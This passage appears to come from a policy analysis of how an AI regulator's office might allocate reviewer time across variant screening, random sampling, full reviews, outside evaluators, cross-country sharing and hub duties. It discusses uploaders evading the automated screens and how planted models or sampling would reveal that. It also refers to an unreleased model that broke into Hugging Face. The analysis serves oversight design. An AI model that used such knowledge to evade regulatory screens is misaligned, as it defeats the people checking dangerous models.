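| Outside reports | 1,600 reports and 89 investigations | 545 | News of unreleased models and private misuse |
| Reserve | | 700 | A quick response to urgent cases |

Each sampled variant takes two days of staff time here because two reviewers check it separately for a day each. Comparing their findings also shows how often a reviewer misses something. Reading 1,600 outside reports at half an hour each takes 100 days. After grouping duplicate reports, the office can spend five days on each of 89 investigations, or 445 days in total.

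Checking screen flags finds more than one dangerous variant per reviewer-day, far more than any other work in the table. A manager who judged the office by the number of cases it confirmed would protect the time spent on flags and cut the random checks. Random checks across the whole list rarely find a dangerous variant, and the 800 days they take would be enough for eight more full reviews.

But the office would then know much less about its own mistakes. Suppose uploaders learn to evade the first automated test, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 50%. After both tests, the reviewers would get 950 flagged variants instead of 1,310, and 450 of the 950 would be dangerous. They would have less work and find fewer dangerous variants, which would look like an improvement. Planted models would expose the drop. The sample might too if the office drew it in concentrated batches, say 60 variants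 from each of six groups it had never checked and 40 from the whole list.

Cutting five full reviews would free 500 days, enough for 1,000 more half-day checks. The best remaining candidates for those checks are the variants that failed the first test and passed the second. About one in 106 of these is dangerous, so the extra checks would find about nine dangerous variants. But the office would leave five base models unreviewed, and these could have 2,500 derivatives between them if their families were as large as the average for Qwen. The full reviews are a better use of the time unless the office has already tested the most important families.

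Document checks help the office choose which models to review in full. The 400 checks could cover all 36 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 364 smaller ones. Without them, the office would have to rely on press releases and benchmark scores to make that choice. Cutting the work on outside reports would save the least time, and the office would lose its main source of news about models that are on no public list, such as the unreleased one that broke into Hugging Face.

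The office keeps 12% of its time in reserve, so planned work takes up 88%. If all the work waited in one queue, the average wait would be 7.6 times the length of a review. However, the document checks and the sample can usually wait a month without much harm. The other planned work takes 3,700 days, or 62% of the office's time, and its average wait would be 1.6 times the length of a review if staff can drop the less urgent work at once. Because reviewers specialise, the wait would be longer for some subjects. The office could release a quarter of the reserve, 175 days, every three months and spend whatever is left at the end of the year on more sampling.

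This division also determines how strict the rule for moving cases up to full review must be. If 15 of the 25 full reviews go to the year's largest models, ten remain for about 2,200 cases from the short and document checks, or one in 220. Moving up 2% of those cases would require 44 full reviews, which would take 4,400 days. A fixed standard of danger could easily let too many through, so the office should compare the candidates every four weeks and move up only the most dangerous one. Time for urgent cases in between would come from the reserve.

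### What to do with 810 confirmed cases

Full reviews of all 810 confirmed variants would take 81,000 reviewer-days, or 13.5 years. Even one day of follow-up for each would exceed the reserve.

The office should instead open one case for each model family. In five days, a reviewer could describe the danger, collect the evidence and choose a remedy. If the 810 variants came from 27 base models, with 30 from each, the cases would take 135 days and leave 565 days in the reserve. The office would still need evidence against each variant it names, because an order against a whole family would also remove harmless variants. The earlier half-day checks have already produced this evidence, which consists of prompts and answers that show what is wrong with each variant.

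For removal, grouping the variants by host makes more sense. If 700 of them were on one hub, the office could send it a single list. The hub could delete the files and block identical uploads, though people who had already downloaded a copy would still have it. A company that runs some of the variants for customers could switch them off.

### Adding capacity from outside

A regulator could start by moving more of its own staff to safety work. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the others have their own duties, so a regulator will soon need outside help.

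A regulator could accredit outside evaluators and pay them to do full reviews. In the EU's version of this, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models and can keep a standing list of them, so that it doesn't need a new selection each time. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical help, including a contract on evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. If supervising an outside review took 15 days of staff time (an assumed figure), ten reviews would take 150 of the example office's reviewer-days instead of 1,000.

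Evaluators who are both skilled and independent are hard to find, because developers hire them too. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership or staff and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, could face questions about their independence if they did that work under contract. A strict ban on such ties might leave hardly anyone to appoint. Requiring evaluators to disclose their ties, and barring them from reviewing a recent client's models, seems a better compromise.

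Regulators in different countries could also share their results. Suppose three offices each complete 25 full reviews a year, and all three review the same 15 leading models but otherwise choose different ones. Together they cover 45 models. If they divided the 15 among themselves, they could cover 75, but a mistake in one office's review would then affect all three. If a review misses a danger 20% of the time and the errors are independent, three reviews would all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Two reviews would both miss it 4% of the time, and the offices could still cover 60 models if they reviewed each leading model twice. They would also need a lasting agreement to share, since a partner can stop publishing, as the American center has.

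Legal duties on model hubs would save the most work on small fine-tunes. The law could require a hub to make uploaders name a parent model, run the regulator's screens on each new file and remove files confirmed to be dangerous. The office would then have far fewer unlabelled variants to trace. But a hub that risks a fine for hosting a dangerous file, and loses little by deleting a harmless one, will probably delete too much. If it removed everything that failed the office's first test, it would delete 11 harmless variants for every dangerous one. The law should therefore require hubs to report flagged files, and to delete them only after a person confirms they are dangerous. Some uploaders would still move to hubs in other countries.

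Fees would let the office hire more reviewers of its own. At $500 per reviewer-day, a full review costs $50,000, about 0.5% of the $10 million that a training run at 10²⁵ FLOP might have cost in 2024. Large developers could easily pay that. Twenty-five such fees a year would fund another 2,500 reviewer-days. But charging for each review would give the office a reason to favor reviewing developers who can pay, and many dangerous fine-tunes come from people who can't. An annual levy on all large developers, whether or not the office reviews their models, would largely avoid this problem. It would also provide a steadier income, which matters because the NVD's backlog began when the government was late in renewing a contract.
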